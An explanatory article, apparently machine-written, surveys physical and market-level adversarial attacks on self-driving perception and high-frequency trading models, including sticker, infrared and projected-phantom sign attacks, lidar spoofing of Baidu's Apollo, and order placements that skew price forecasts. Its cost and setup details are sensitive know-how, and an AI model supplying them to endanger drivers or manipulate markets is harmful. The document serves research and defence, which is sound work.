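# Adversarial attacks on autonomous vehicles and automated trading systems that an outsider can carry out through the shared environment

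## What an outsider can change in the world an agent observes

An adversarial attack is a deliberate attempt to make a machine-learning model or an automated agent err. Much of the research concerns image classifiers, programs that label pictures, and the researcher usually edits the picture's pixel values directly. The person who wants to mislead a self-driving car or an automated trading program is often an outsider who cannot edit its input this way. *Adversarial Policies* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2019) describes what such a person can and cannot do. A pedestrian can walk into view of a car's camera and change the image in ways physics allows, but cannot add noise to chosen pixels or make a building disappear. A trader can send orders to an exchange, which then appear in the market data that a rival's program reads, but cannot alter other people's orders.

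An outsider here is a third party with no access to the victim's software, hardware or private data feed. An observation is the data an agent receives about the world, such as a camera image, a stream of prices, or a scan from a lidar (a sensor that measures distance by timing reflected laser pulses). The outsider changes something in the shared environment, and the change reaches the victim through its own sensors or data feed.

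### Editing the observation and changing the world

Let *s* be the state of the world and *g* the process that turns a state into an observation, so that the victim normally receives *o* = *g*(*s*). A direct attack leaves *s* unchanged and replaces *o* with *o* + *d*, where *d* is a set of numbers the attacker chooses. In an environmental attack, the attacker takes an action *a* that changes the state from *s* to *s′*, and the victim observes *g*(*s′*). The attacker chooses only *a*. Physics or the rules of the exchange determine *s′*, and the victim's equipment determines *g*.

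Gleave and colleagues model this as a two-player game in which the next state depends on the current state, both players' actions and chance. They hold the victim's behaviour fixed, because developers of safety-critical systems normally validate a model and then freeze it. A fixed victim is part of the attacker's environment, so the attacker only has to learn which actions succeed. The attacker can watch the victim act without limit but never sees the model's weights. An adversarial policy is a way of behaving that one agent learns under these conditions and that makes another agent fail through what that agent observes.

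If nothing limits *d*, a direct attacker can produce any observation the input format allows, including images that no camera would ever take. An environmental attacker can produce *g*(*s′*) only for states *s′* that some available action leads to, which is a subset of those observations and usually a far smaller one. For example, a sticker on a wall changes only the pixels where it appears, and it changes them together and in different ways as the car approaches.

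The smaller set can still contain very large changes. Most work on image classifiers caps the size of *d* so that a person would not notice the edit, but this convention does not limit *a*. A lorry that pulls across the lane alters most of the image at once. Once *d* is capped, neither set contains the other, because someone editing pixels can no longer make a change as large as the lorry's, and the lorry driver cannot produce the faint speckle of edited pixels.

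In *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*, Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019) described how changing a model's measurements relates to changing the real object being measured. They tested their formalism on malware, but it covers any domain in which a model receives measurements of a real object. Suppose an attacker has computed the ideal change δ* to the measurements *x*. Altering the real object usually yields *x* + δ* + η, where η represents side effects, meaning changes to features that occur only because the altered object must remain valid. For example, a board that hides a road sign also hides the tree behind it and casts a shadow. The attacker does not choose these side effects, which may help or hinder the attack.

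Four kinds of constraint shape what is left:

- which alterations the attacker can make at all;
- what the object must go on doing afterwards;
- whether it still looks plausible to a person;
- whether the effect survives ordinary processing such as filtering or compression.

Pierazzi and colleagues prove that an attack through the real object exists only if an attack on the model's numerical input exists under the corresponding limits. They also prove that the converse holds if the attacker can produce every permitted change in that input through some valid alteration of the object. Someone who can edit an image file meets this condition because they can set each pixel separately, but someone with a sticker does not. An attack with the sticker may still be possible, but the attacker has to search among the few changes they can make, and perhaps none of them will work. A successful experiment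 on image files therefore shows that a necessary condition for an attack on the road is met, but not that such an attack exists.

### Adversarial examples, knowledge and success

NIST (2025), the US standards institute, defines an evasion attack as one that modifies the input to a model already in use. The modified input is called an adversarial example, and it resembles the original but changes the prediction to one the attacker wants. Gleave and colleagues follow a broader definition that includes any input an attacker designed to cause a mistake. The broader definition suits environmental attacks better, because a lorry across the lane need not resemble an original input.

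How an attacker finds such an input depends on what he knows. In a white-box attack, he knows everything about the model. A classifier gives each possible label a score, and because he knows the model's weights, he can calculate how changing each input number would affect the scores. He then adjusts the input step by step until the label he wants scores highest. NIST notes that white-box attacks rest on very strong assumptions and that researchers use them mainly to test a system against the worst case. In a black-box attack, he knows little or nothing about the model's internals, though he may be able to submit inputs and see the outputs. In a gray-box attack, he has partial knowledge, such as the model's design but not its weights.

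Even a black-box attack can require more access than an outsider has. Unlike a company that sells image recognition over the internet, a trading firm does not let strangers send trial data to its model. The attacker must then rely on transfer, which means preparing the attack on their own model, often a substitute trained on similar data, and counting on it to work on the victim's price model too.

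An attack success rate is the share of attempts that meet a study's own definition of success, and these definitions vary widely. *Adversarial Attacks on Machine Learning Systems for High-Frequency Trading* (Goldblum, Schwarzschild and colleagues, 2021) counts an attack prepared in advance as fooling a price model only on inputs that the model had classified correctly before the attack and that did not already have the label the attacker wanted. The models classified between 34 and 37 per cent of test inputs correctly, compared with 33 per cent for guessing. This success rate therefore covers a minority of the inputs, and it does not show whether anyone would have traded.

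### From sensors to steering

*SoK* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2025), a survey of 121 papers on sensor attacks and defences, describes the usual design of a self-driving car as a chain of modules. Cameras, lidar, radar, satellite positioning and motion sensors supply the raw data. Perception software finds and labels objects in the data, while localisation software works out where the car is, often using a detailed map. Tracking links detections over time, so that a car seen in twenty successive frames is treated as one moving car. Prediction estimates where the tracked objects will go. Planning chooses a path and a speed, and control turns these into steering, throttle and brake commands.

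Other designs give more of this work to a single neural network. *Attacking Autonomous Driving Agents with Adversarial Machine Learning* (Wong, Li and colleagues, 2025) examines open-source driving agents that research teams had entered in a competition on the CARLA driving simulator. In some agents, the network issues driving commands directly. In others, it outputs waypoints, which are points for the car to pass through, and a conventional feedback controller converts them into steering. Some agents also compare the waypoints with the GPS route and override the network when the two diverge too far.

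An attack has component success when it fools a model, and system-level success when it changes what the whole vehicle or trading system does. The first does not guarantee the second, because all these stages come between a fooled model and a dangerous manoeuvre. In *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023) compared the two. They printed full-size stop signs carrying attack patterns from earlier research and filmed them from a road at distances of 4 to 45 metres. They recorded how often four object detectors missed each sign, then fed those rates into a simulator in which a tracker, a planner and a controller drove the car. The most effective pattern had a success rate of 71.2 per cent against its detector, but the simulated car never ran the stop sign at 25, 30 or 35 miles per hour.

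The reason is the tracker. A car at 30 miles per hour needs about 15 metres to brake. Between 15 and 20 metres from the altered sign, one of the detectors still detected it in 90.4 per cent of frames, which was more than enough for the tracker to register the sign and keep tracking it through a few missed detections.

Even the 71.2 per cent figure overstates the attack's effect. It is the average share of frames in which the detector missed the sign across nine distance ranges, and in the five ranges beyond 20 metres that detector found almost no stop signs, altered or not. Averaging the published figures for an ordinary sign in the same way gives a miss rate of about 66 per cent. Wang and colleagues then redesigned the attacks to account for the sign's apparent size at each distance and the car's braking behaviour, and report that the violation rate rose by around 70 per cent. Their result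 suggests that the earlier attacks were weak and that researchers had scored them poorly, but it does not show that cars are safe from such attacks in general.

Wong and colleagues found a similar gap when the attacker tried to steer the car, but not when the attacker tried to stop it. Patterns placed in the simulated street made all three tested agents stop. Patterns meant to steer a car out of its lane bent the path that the network proposed, but the car stayed in its lane. In one agent, TCP, the GPS rules had overridden the network, and the attack worked once the researchers switched those rules off. A second agent, NEAT, held its course even without its rules, probably because of its controller. Stopping a car is easier because the attacker doesn't have to move it in a particular direction, and a car that stops without reason in traffic is also a hazard.

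Later stages can also make an error worse. In a demonstration on recorded driving data, Zhang and colleagues switched a nearby vehicle's label from car to motorcycle for half a second. The tracker treated the motorcycle as a new object and dropped the car and its history, so the prediction module had no forecast for a vehicle that was still there.

### From data feed to order

An automated trading system has a shorter chain. A data feed supplies prices, orders and sometimes news text. A prediction model estimates where the price will go. Execution rules then determine whether to buy or sell, how much and when, given the firm's transaction costs, speed and regulatory constraints. The system sends its orders to the exchange, where they become part of the data that everyone else observes.

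The central piece of that data is the limit order book, the exchange's list of unfilled buy and sell orders by price and size. An invented book of five lines shows how it works:

| Side | Price | Shares |
|---|---|---|
| Sell | $10.03 | 400 |
| Sell | $10.02 | 300 |
| Sell | $10.01 | 200 |
| Buy | $10.00 | 250 |
| Buy | $9.99 | 500 |

The lowest asking price is $10.01 and the highest bid is $10.00, so no trade takes place. If someone now orders 150 shares at $10.01, the exchange fills the order at once, leaving 50 shares on that line. Each line may combine orders from many traders, and the exchange generally fills the earliest first. An unmatched order stays in the book until somebody trades against it or its owner cancels it.

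Goldblum and colleagues compress each snapshot of the book into one number, the average of all the listed prices weighted by the shares at each. Their models use a minute of these averages to forecast whether the average will rise, fall or stay about level ten seconds later. In the book above, the average is about $10.009. If an outsider adds an order to buy 1,000 shares at $9.99, it drops to about $10.002, although nobody has traded and the best prices on both sides have not changed. In the notation used earlier, the new order is *a*, the book with that order added is *s′*, and its average is *g*(*s′*). The outsider can reduce another seller's 300 shares to 30 only by buying 270 of them.

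An outsider can change a trading system's input more precisely than a vehicle's. A vehicle's camera captures a sticker at varying angles and in varying light, which changes how the sticker appears to the model. An exchange publishes the outsider's order unaltered and sends everyone the same data, so Goldblum and colleagues describe their attacker as directly controlling the input signal. The attacker controls only their own orders, however, and other traders may fill those orders while they remain in the book.

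### What a road or a market lets a stranger do

An attack is physically realisable if a person can carry it out by changing objects, signals or movements that the victim's sensors pick up. Markets need a second term because the limits there come from an institution. An attack is institutionally realisable if it consists of steps that a market or other institution accepts from an ordinary participant, within its limits on capital, timing and access. Goldblum and colleagues distinguish capital, the money a trader would need if all his orders were filled, from loss, which they measure by the change in the value of his assets by the end of the attack. An attack may require a lot of capital and still lose the trader little money.

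Neither term implies that the act is lawful. Spoofing, which means placing orders with the intent to cancel them before they are filled, has been illegal in the United States since the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010. An exchange's computer still accepts the orders because an order has no field for intent to cancel. Defacing a stop sign is also illegal but easy. Conversely, an outsider may be unable to do something that no law forbids. For example, a broker will refuse a million-dollar order from a person with $500.

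### Four questions about any reported attack

An attack counts as an outsider's only if an outsider could perform every step. A step that only an insider could take may be easy to overlook, such as starting the attack at the exact moment when the victim's software begins to process a frame.

Some attacks require knowledge that an outsider may not have. In the trading study by Goldblum and colleagues, the first attacks used the victim's model and the whole minute of market data, so the attacker chose early orders knowing what happened later. The researchers call this scenario entirely unrealistic, and then test order sequences that they prepared in advance on other models. Zhang and colleagues raise a similar doubt about an attack on satellite positioning whose designers tuned the false signal using the victim's own lidar image. Wong and colleagues gave their attacker the weights of the driving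 model but no access to the controller or the rules, which is plausible if the car's maker uses a model that anyone can download.

Many studies do not test whether an attack changes the behaviour of the whole system. Cars commonly combine several sensors, so a camera may still detect what the lidar has missed, but Zhang and colleagues found that researchers had tested only 4 of 59 attacks on object detection or localisation against such a combination. The trading study measured whether the forecast was wrong on recorded Nasdaq data, and did not require an execution rule to act on it.

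**Was the victim a deployed product, a research model or a simulation?** Wong and colleagues know of no real vehicle that uses any of their three agents. Wang and colleagues combined detection rates from a real road with a simulated car, whose planner and speed controller came from two existing driving systems. In a simulator, researchers can repeat a crash safely, and the car's response changes what the camera sees next, which doesn't happen in a test on stored images. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) cites the stop-sign result as a reason to run the same feedback loop on physical hardware, where the lens, the motors and the delays between them are real.

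## Altered traffic signs and production cars

Many new cars can read traffic signs. For *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) checked the websites and manuals of the 15 best-selling car brands in the United States and found that at least 13 offer this function. A camera behind the windscreen films the road, a neural network detects the signs, and the dashboard displays a stop sign or the current speed limit. Some cars, including Teslas, also respond to signs automatically.

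An outsider can interfere with sign reading in three ways. A hiding attack makes the car miss a real sign. An appearing attack makes it detect a sign where there is none. A misreading attack makes it mistake one sign for another, for example a 30 km/h limit for an 80 km/h limit.

### Stickers, posters and one real car

Researchers were testing printed attacks on road signs by 2017. Some put stickers on a real sign and others covered its whole face with a poster. The press soon reported that stickers could confuse a self-driving car, but the systems attacked were almost always research models. Wang and colleagues list six sticker or poster attacks from 2017 to 2024 that, in physical tests, hid signs from a recognition system or made it detect signs that weren't there. Only two of the six teams had tested a commercial car, and each tested only one car model.

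Morgulis, Kreines and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs*, tried instead to make a car misread signs. They worked for the car-electronics company Harman and had no access to the car's software. They designed altered speed-limit signs using their own classifier, tested about 1,500 of them on a second one, and printed a few of those that fooled it most reliably. The car, which had a production sign reader, then drove laps of a test track in the Negev desert at 30 to 70 km/h, past both altered and ordinary signs. About 40 per cent of the altered signs fooled the sign reader, and those signs did so on almost every lap.

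The team hand-picked the signs, so 40 per cent is not the chance that any one altered sign will work. The figure also depends on what counted as a success. Morgulis and colleagues included cases where the car read the speed they wanted and cases where its sign reader unexpectedly froze for about a minute. They counted it as a failure when the car ignored the sign, because that is a reasonable response to a doctored sign. Someone trying to hide a speed limit would count that result as a success.

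### Thirty combinations on four cars

Ningfei Wang, who also led the 2023 study of stop signs and a simulated car, presented the commercial test with his co-authors in February 2025. They tested four borrowed or rented cars from model years 2023 and 2024. Under an agreement with the makers, they did not reveal which four of five candidate models they used (Tesla Model 3, Toyota Camry, Nissan Sentra, Mazda CX-30 and Hyundai Tucson), and labeled the cars C1 to C4. C1 reads only stop signs, C3 and C4 read only speed limits, and C2 reads both, for a total of five sign-reading functions.

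The researchers tried three published hiding attacks that use stickers (RP2, SIB and FTE) against each of the five functions. Because the cars' software is secret, they prepared each attack separately on two publicly available detectors and relied on the attacks transferring to the cars. This gave 30 combinations of function, attack and detector. None of the original teams had released its code, so Wang and colleagues rebuilt the attacks and checked them on research models, where they worked about as well as the published versions or better.

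The tests took place on the roof of a car park on sunny afternoons. A driver drove at 5 mph towards a stop sign or a 25 mph sign from about 50 metres away, three times for each combination. The attack succeeded if the car failed to display the sign when the driver needed it. With unaltered signs, every car displayed the right sign every time.

| Attack | Success on unfamiliar research models, as first published | Combinations that fooled a production car |
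|---|---|---|
| RP2 | 18.9% | 1 of 10 |
| SIB | 46.1% | 1 of 10 |
| FTE | 89.8% | 0 of 10 |
| All three | 51.6% on average | 2 of 30 (6.67%) |

Twenty-eight combinations had no effect in any run. The other two, both attacks on C2's stop-sign function, worked in all three runs. None of the six attacks worked on C2's speed-limit function. Published transfer rates predicted these results poorly. FTE, which had the highest rate and had fooled an unnamed commercial car in its original paper, failed in every run. RP2 hid the stop sign from C2 in all three runs when the researchers prepared it on one of the two detectors, even though it had the lowest rate.

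Three failed runs for one combination do not prove that the car is immune, because an attack that works 30 per cent of the time would fail three times in a row about a third of the time. The 84 failed runs together are much better evidence that these attacks do not work on cars in general. Wang and colleagues estimate that their results apply to at least 33.2 per cent of sign-reading systems sold in the United States in 2023. That estimate is generous, because it counts every car sold by all five candidate brands, including the one they did not test.

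The researchers compared altered signs with clean ones but not with signs carrying plain stickers. D'Urso, Sakib and colleagues (2026) made that comparison on a small research car in *Physical Evaluation of Naturalistic Adversarial Patches for Camera-Based Traffic-Sign Detection*. Their largest computed patches lowered the detector's confidence in a stop sign from 0.78 by 0.32 to 0.36 at 30 centimetres, but barely changed it at 90 centimetres. At 60 centimetres, a plain black square reduced confidence by 0.15, more than any computed pattern did. Part of a measured effect may therefore come from covering the sign. In C2's case, the pattern probably mattered as well, since RP2 stickers worked when prepared on one detector but not when prepared on the other.

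*RACF* (2026) reports a similar result from another small car that brakes for stop signs. Success depended mainly on how much of the sign the patch covered, and the strong attacks covered at least 90 per cent of it. A stranger could get much the same effect by hanging a board over the sign. The experimenters also applied the patch only once the car was detecting the sign stably, and timed it to the critical braking phase. Someone at the roadside cannot see when a car's software has reached either point.

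### Signs that the car remembers

While investigating the low success rate, Wang and colleagues found that some cars store signs by location. They parked each car, showed it a real sign for one to three seconds, removed the sign and waited 20 to 60 seconds. Then they drove past the spot. In every run, C2, C3 and C4 behaved as if the sign were still there and cleared it from memory only when they passed its position. C1 never retained the sign. Ordinary tracking software drops an object within about three seconds of last detecting it.

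The researchers call this spatial memorisation. It suits drivers' needs because a stop sign applies until the car reaches it, even if a lorry briefly blocks the view. A speed limit applies from the sign onwards, and the three cars that read speed limits display a new limit only as they pass the sign.

For an attacker, this memory makes hiding harder and inventing easier. Suppose that a car has *n* separate chances to detect and remember a sign as it approaches, that the attack succeeds at each chance with probability *p*, and that the outcomes are independent. To hide a real sign, the attacker has to succeed at every chance, because a single detection is enough for the car to remember it. The probability is the product of *n* equal factors:

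P(hide) = *p*ⁿ

To invent a sign, the attacker needs to succeed only once. All *n* attempts fail with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so

P(invent) = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

With *n* = 10 independent chances, a hiding attack that works 90 per cent of the time has a probability of 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 per cent, of working every time. An inventing attack that works 10 per cent of the time has a probability of 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 per cent, of working at least once.

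| Success at each chance | Hiding a sign, 10 chances | Inventing a sign, 10 chances |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | almost 0% | 65% |
| 0.50 | 0.1% | 99.9% |
| 0.90 | 35% | almost 100% |
| 0.99 | 90% | almost 100% |

Treating the outcomes as independent is a simplification, because the stickers, the light and the network stay the same throughout the approach. An attack that fails at 20 metres will probably fail at 18 metres too. If all the outcomes on one approach were identical, both probabilities would equal *p*, and hiding a sign would be no harder than inventing one. Real attacks fall somewhere between independent and identical outcomes. Although C2 stores the signs it detects, two sticker designs hid the stop sign from it on every approach, which would be very unlikely unless *p* was close to 1 at every distance.

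A slower car has more chances to detect the sign. Covering 50 metres takes about 22 seconds at 5 mph and about four at 30 mph. If the car needs a full second to store a sign, it has 22 chances at the lower speed and four at the higher. With *p* = 0.9, the probability of hiding the sign is about 10 per cent at 5 mph and 66 per cent at 30 mph. The slow tests on the car-park roof therefore made the attacks less likely to succeed, and some of the 28 that failed might work at road speed.

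A car may also need to detect a sign in more than one frame before it reacts. The simulated car in *AdROD* (2026) begins to stop only after detecting a stop sign in three frames within a short time, two of them in a row. This makes it harder to invent a sign that isn't there and easier to hide a real one than if one frame were enough. The tests also distinguish a missed stop from a marginal one, in which the car stops on the line or slightly beyond it. The formula for hiding counts a late detection as a failed attack, although the car can still end up over the line.

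### The published success rates, recalculated

Wang and colleagues use the same reasoning in two metrics, SysHA for hiding attacks and SysAA for appearing attacks. Both let the success rate vary with distance. The number of chances is *n* = *d*/(*vt*), where *d* is the distance at which the car can first detect the sign, *v* is its speed, and *t* is how long it must see a sign to remember it. If researchers measure success rates *f*₁ to *f*ₖ in *k* equal distance ranges, each range contains *n*/*k* chances, and

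SysHA = (*f*₁ × *f*₂ × … × *f*ₖ)^(*n*/*k*)

SysAA = 1 − [(1 − *f*₁) × (1 − *f*₂) × … × (1 − *f*ₖ)]^(*n*/*k*)

When every rate equals *p*, these reduce to the two simpler formulas.

RP2's measured success depends heavily on the metric. Against a detector whose internals the attacker knew, its stickers hid a stop sign in 100 per cent of frames at 25 to 30 metres but in only 10 per cent at 5 to 10 metres. The average over six ranges is 56.8 per cent. For a car at 30 mph that needs half a second to remember a sign, SysHA is only about 2 per cent, because the car will almost certainly detect the sign at close range. Wang and colleagues report a SysHA of 6.6 per cent when averaging over speeds from 25 to 35 mph and memory times from 0.05 to 1 second.

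| Attack | Known model: average over distances | Known model: SysHA | Unfamiliar models: average over distances | Unfamiliar models: SysHA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RP2 | 56.8% | 6.6% | 42.6% | 14.5% |
| SIB | 87.1% | 45.1% | 38.9% | 12.4% |
| FTE | 47.5% | 5.2% | 35.7% | 11.0% |

The SIB team had also published an inventing attack, and the two metrics rank its hiding and inventing attacks in opposite orders. By the usual average, hiding was about three times as successful as inventing on a known model. With memory taken into account, hiding succeeded 45.1 per cent of the time and inventing 87.6 per cent. On unfamiliar models, the rates were 12.4 per cent for hiding and 64.2 per cent for inventing.

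Wang and colleagues note that their revised average success rate for hiding attacks on unfamiliar models, 12.6 per cent, is close to the low rate they measured on real cars, and they take this as a sign that memory is a major cause of the attacks' failures. Their results suggest that it can't be the only cause. C1 has no such memory and still resisted all six attacks, and the only function an attack fooled belongs to a car that has it. Differences between the cars' networks and the research models must account for some of the failures.

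The researchers did not test attacks that make a car detect a nonexistent sign on the four cars. They calculated the rates for these attacks by combining research models with the memory they observed in C2, C3 and C4. The announcement from their university, UC Irvine (2025), goes further and states that such attacks can make nonexistent signs appear to some autonomous vehicles. In it, Wang says that the memory makes spoofing a stop sign "much easier than we expected". The calculation supports his claim, but the tests on the four cars do not show it.

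*Dynamic Deception* (2026) tests an attack in which pedestrians carry printed patches and walk close together so that a car's detector classifies them as a stop sign. They can keep pace with the car to stay in view and end the attack by moving apart. Fooling the detector did not always make the car stop. In several tests it kept going even though the detector reported a stop sign far more often than a pedestrian. The paper leaves the explanation to future research.

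### Infrared light on a sign

Unlike a sticker, light projected onto a sign can be switched off, and some of it is invisible to people. Camera sensors respond to near-infrared light, and carmakers often leave out the filter that would block it because the filter makes a camera worse in the dark. In *Targeted Physical Evasion Attacks in the Near-Infrared Domain*, presented in February 2026, Zimmer, Lachnit and colleagues cast an infrared pattern onto a sign from the roadside. A camera records the pattern, but a passer-by sees an ordinary sign. They report that the equipment costs under $50 and takes tens of seconds to set up.

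The researchers tested five goals: lowering a speed limit, raising one, turning a stop sign into a speed limit, causing any misreading at all, and hiding the sign. With a stationary camera, all ten patterns for each goal succeeded indoors, and success rates in an outdoor car park were between 80 and 100 per cent. For the moving tests, they drove a vehicle past the sign and measured the share of video frames in which the attack worked. It was 80 to 99 per cent at 10 km/h and 84 to 98 per cent at 30 km/h.

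The attacked models were openly available ones trained on public collections of sign photographs, not the sign readers of production cars. The images came from two camera modules of a type used in driving systems. In the test that reached 30 km/h, the vehicle only carried the camera, and the attack hid the sign in 85.7 per cent of frames at that speed. If a car with spatial memory, which retains a sign once it is detected, had ten independent chances to detect the sign, the same rate would give about a 21 per cent probability of hiding it for the whole approach. The true figure could be much higher, because the errors in the videos were not independent. In one video of 163 frames, a targeted misreading never failed for more than one frame in a row.

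The attacker in this study could see the score that a classifier gave each label, but a stranger cannot see those scores in someone else's car. Zimmer and colleagues suggest that the stranger could buy the same model of car and watch its dashboard, but a dashboard shows only the final result. Otherwise, the stranger has to rely on transfer, where an attack built against one system also fools another. Transfer worked in 56 to 77 per cent of digital tests between different classifiers and in about 93 per cent between the two detectors.

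Daylight is a greater obstacle. The physical tests took place with about 1,000 lux of light falling on the sign, whereas the sunny afternoons on which Wang and colleagues tested their four cars measured 25,000 to 30,000 lux. In simulations at 5,000 lux, attempts to make a German stop sign read as a speed limit succeeded about 1 per cent of the time, down from 76 per cent in near darkness. Attempts to hide the sign still succeeded 56 or 85 per cent of the time, depending on the detector. The method therefore suits dusk, night and dull days.

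Other invisible-light attacks have similar limits. In *The Fluorescent Veil* (2024), the attacker puts a fluorescent material on a sign and uses an ultraviolet lamp to make the material glow. At night, hiding a sign from the recognition model and making the model misread one each succeeded more than 80 per cent of the time. Hiding worked poorly above 2,000 lux, but making the model detect a nonexistent sign worked even in clear daylight. The lamp must be fairly close to the sign. These outdoor tests mostly measured the recognition model rather than a whole vehicle. *The Spectrum Strikes Back* (2026) reports that, in digital simulation, a small infrared display made classifiers misread a stop sign and a German 30 km/h sign.

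### Phantom signs and figures

An outsider can fake a sign with an ordinary picture of one, without computing a pattern. In *Phantom of the ADAS*, Nassi, Mirsky and colleagues (2020) tested such pictures of signs and people, which they call phantoms, on two commercial driver-assistance systems. When they inserted a stop sign into an advertisement on a digital billboard for a fraction of a second, a Tesla Model X on Autopilot stopped in the middle of the road. The Tesla also braked when they projected a pedestrian onto the road surface. The other system, the Mobileye 630, gave its driver false notifications of both projected and displayed signs.

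Accounts differ on how brief the image can be, but a driver could easily miss it at any of the reported durations. The team's summary gives 0.125 seconds for the billboard test with the Tesla. Vumetric's *Split-Second Phantom Images Fool Autopilots* (2020), which repeats a press report, gives 0.42 seconds as the time that reliably fooled the Tesla and 0.125 seconds for the Mobileye device.

Nassi and colleagues estimate that the equipment costs a few hundred dollars. The attacker doesn't need to know anything about the victim's software, but does need a projector near the road, perhaps carried by a drone, or control of a billboard. Taking control of a billboard may mean breaking into its computer, but the attacker is still an outsider to the car because that computer belongs to someone else.

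This is stronger evidence of system-level success than the sticker or infrared studies provide, because a production car changed its speed. However, the Tesla ran older driving hardware (versions 2.5 and 3), so the results do not show how later cars would react. Nassi and colleagues believe the Tesla braked because its designers preferred a needless stop to a collision, and so had the car act on camera detections even when radar and ultrasonic sensors detected nothing. A maker cannot simply drop this policy, because it protects real pedestrians whom the other sensors miss.

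### From a wrong sign to a wrong manoeuvre

In many cars with driver assistance, when an attack hides a sign, the immediate result is a missing symbol on the dashboard. The driver can usually still see the sign, since stickers leave most of it visible and infrared light doesn't change how it looks to people. The attack is therefore dangerous mainly to drivers who rely on the display. In a car that reacts to signs by itself, the driver has to notice that it isn't slowing down and take over. If the attack makes the car detect a stop sign that isn't there, the driver has less time to step in, because the car may brake before the driver understands why. The driver behind has no warning.

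A robotaxi has no driver to correct it, but it may have a detailed map. If the map contains a stop sign, the planner can stop for it even when the camera misses it. A map helps less against a fake sign, because road crews put up temporary signs that no map contains, and a cautious vehicle can't simply ignore an unexpected one. Zimmer and colleagues argue that maps are often out of date or missing at construction sites and on new roads, and that a car whose camera reads 20 km/h where its map gives 80 will probably brake. They did not test this. UC Irvine's announcement mentions Waymo's robotaxis as a reason to care about sign attacks, but neither the university's researchers nor the teams behind the infrared and phantom attacks tested a robotaxi.

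Ordinary cars may have no map to check the camera's reading against. For 12 of the 13 brands with sign reading, including all those they tested, Wang and colleagues found no evidence that the maker combines the camera with another source. A map could not have affected their results anyway, because they set up the signs on a roof.

Because the car's software stores earlier detections, a defence against a hiding attack has to restore only one detection during the approach. Cutting the attack's success rate at each of ten chances from 99 to 90 per cent lowers its overall probability of success from 90 to 35 per cent. By contrast, a defence against an inventing attack has to prevent a false detection at every chance.

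Several teams have built defences, with uneven results:

- **Against phantoms:** Nassi and colleagues combined four small networks that judge an object's light, context, surface and depth. Together they caught 99.4 per cent of phantoms without rejecting a real object.
- **Against infrared patterns:** Zimmer and colleagues count the separate shapes in the image of a sign, because their patterns add many. This cut the attack's success to about 2 per cent for stationary cameras, but only to 25 per cent from a moving vehicle, where distant signs are small. Image smoothing and retraining on attacked images left it above 60 per cent.
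- **Against stickers:** In *Distilling Vision-Language Models for Robust Traffic Sign Perception in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), four classifiers looked at a stickered 35 mph sign from four distances. They read it correctly in 12 of 16 cases with the defence and 6 of 16 without it. The attacker had not adapted the stickers to the defended models.

Three of the teams reported their findings to the companies. Wang and colleagues informed the manufacturers of all four cars. Nassi and colleagues kept Tesla and Mobileye informed by email for several months. Zimmer and colleagues told Mercedes, Mobileye, Tesla and the sensor makers Sony and OnSemi, and keep a public web page for the companies' responses. None of the three teams describes a maker changing a product as a result.

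## False signals sent to lidar, radar and satellite positioning

Lidar, radar and satellite receivers work by timing signals, so an outsider can send them false signals directly, without altering a physical object such as a road sign that a camera films.

A lidar fires a short laser pulse in a known direction and waits for the reflection. If the reflection arrives after time *t*, the pulse has travelled to the object and back at the speed of light, *c*, so the distance to the object is

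*d* = *ct*/2

Light covers about 30 metres in 100 nanoseconds (billionths of a second), but a lidar pulse has to travel out and back, so a delay of 100 nanoseconds adds about 15 metres to the measured distance. The lidar repeats the measurement in thousands of directions and builds a point cloud, a three-dimensional set of points where its pulses hit something.

An ordinary lidar cannot identify which laser produced the light it receives. If light from another source arrives while the lidar is waiting for a reflection, it may record a point where there is nothing, at a distance that depends on the arrival time. An outsider can also suppress real points by sending so much light that false returns displace the true ones. Researchers call both methods lidar spoofing, which is unrelated to the market offence called spoofing. In *Rethinking Sensor Spoofing Attacks against Robotic Vehicles*, Xu,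 Han and colleagues (2023) say the equipment costs more than $1,000 and people in the victim's car are unlikely to notice the attack.

### Sixty points that pass for a car

By 2017 researchers had made lidars record false points, but nobody knew whether a driving system would treat those points as an obstacle. In *Adversarial Sensor Attack on LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* (2019), Cao, Zhou and colleagues tested this on Apollo, the open-source driving system of the Chinese company Baidu. In a laboratory, they sent false signals to a Velodyne VLP-16, a lidar with 16 lasers. They could create about 100 false points within a horizontal angle of 8 degrees, but only about 60 of them reliably. They then added false points to data Baidu had recorded on roads in Sunnyvale, California, and ran Apollo's detection software on the result.

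The researchers first tried attacks that ignored how the software worked. They replayed points from their own laboratory and from an earlier study, placing them at 100 different angles around the car. They also tried 100 random shapes of 160 points each, which was more than the equipment could produce but fewer than the thousand a real car nearby can return. Apollo did not detect an obstacle in any of these tests.

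Apollo converts the point cloud into a grid of 512 by 512 cells seen from above. For each cell it calculates features such as the number of points and their greatest height, and a neural network estimates how likely the cell is to be part of an obstacle. The software then groups the likely cells. Cao and colleagues treated their false points as a single group that they could rotate, move nearer or farther, and stretch in height, within the limits they had measured in the laboratory. They searched for the placement that gave the highest obstacle scores at a chosen spot ahead of the car.

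Ordinary optimisation, which improves a placement in small steps, often got stuck because the score fluctuated with small changes and hardly responded to large ones. An attempt counted as a success if Apollo detected an obstacle 2 to 8 metres ahead. Starting from many different placements raised the average success rate from 18.9 to 43.3 per cent. With 60 points, the rate was about 75 per cent. These figures come from 300 frames of one 30-second recording that Baidu made with a 64-laser lidar rather than the 16-laser model used in the laboratory.

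So few false points were enough partly because Apollo added other points to them. In one case, it combined 20 false points with nearby reflections from the road surface and detected a 283-point obstacle. The overhead grid discards much of the height information that would separate a car from the road beneath it. Cao and colleagues suggest filtering out ground reflections first or giving the network more information about height.

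The team also ran frames in which the attack had succeeded through Apollo's simulator. A car travelling at 43 km/h stopped within a second, and a car waiting at a red light stayed there after the light turned green. Apollo could not drive around the false obstacle because by default it needs at least 15 metres to pass a stationary object. Stopping from 43 km/h in one second takes a deceleration of about 1.2 times gravity, which is more than most road cars can achieve. The simulator does not model physics and its car follows the plan exactly, so the result shows only that the false obstacle changed the plan.

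Cao and colleagues did not attack a moving vehicle, and acknowledge that aiming at the lidar of a passing car would be hard. They also assumed the attacker knew the whole detection model, which an outsider might have to reverse-engineer.

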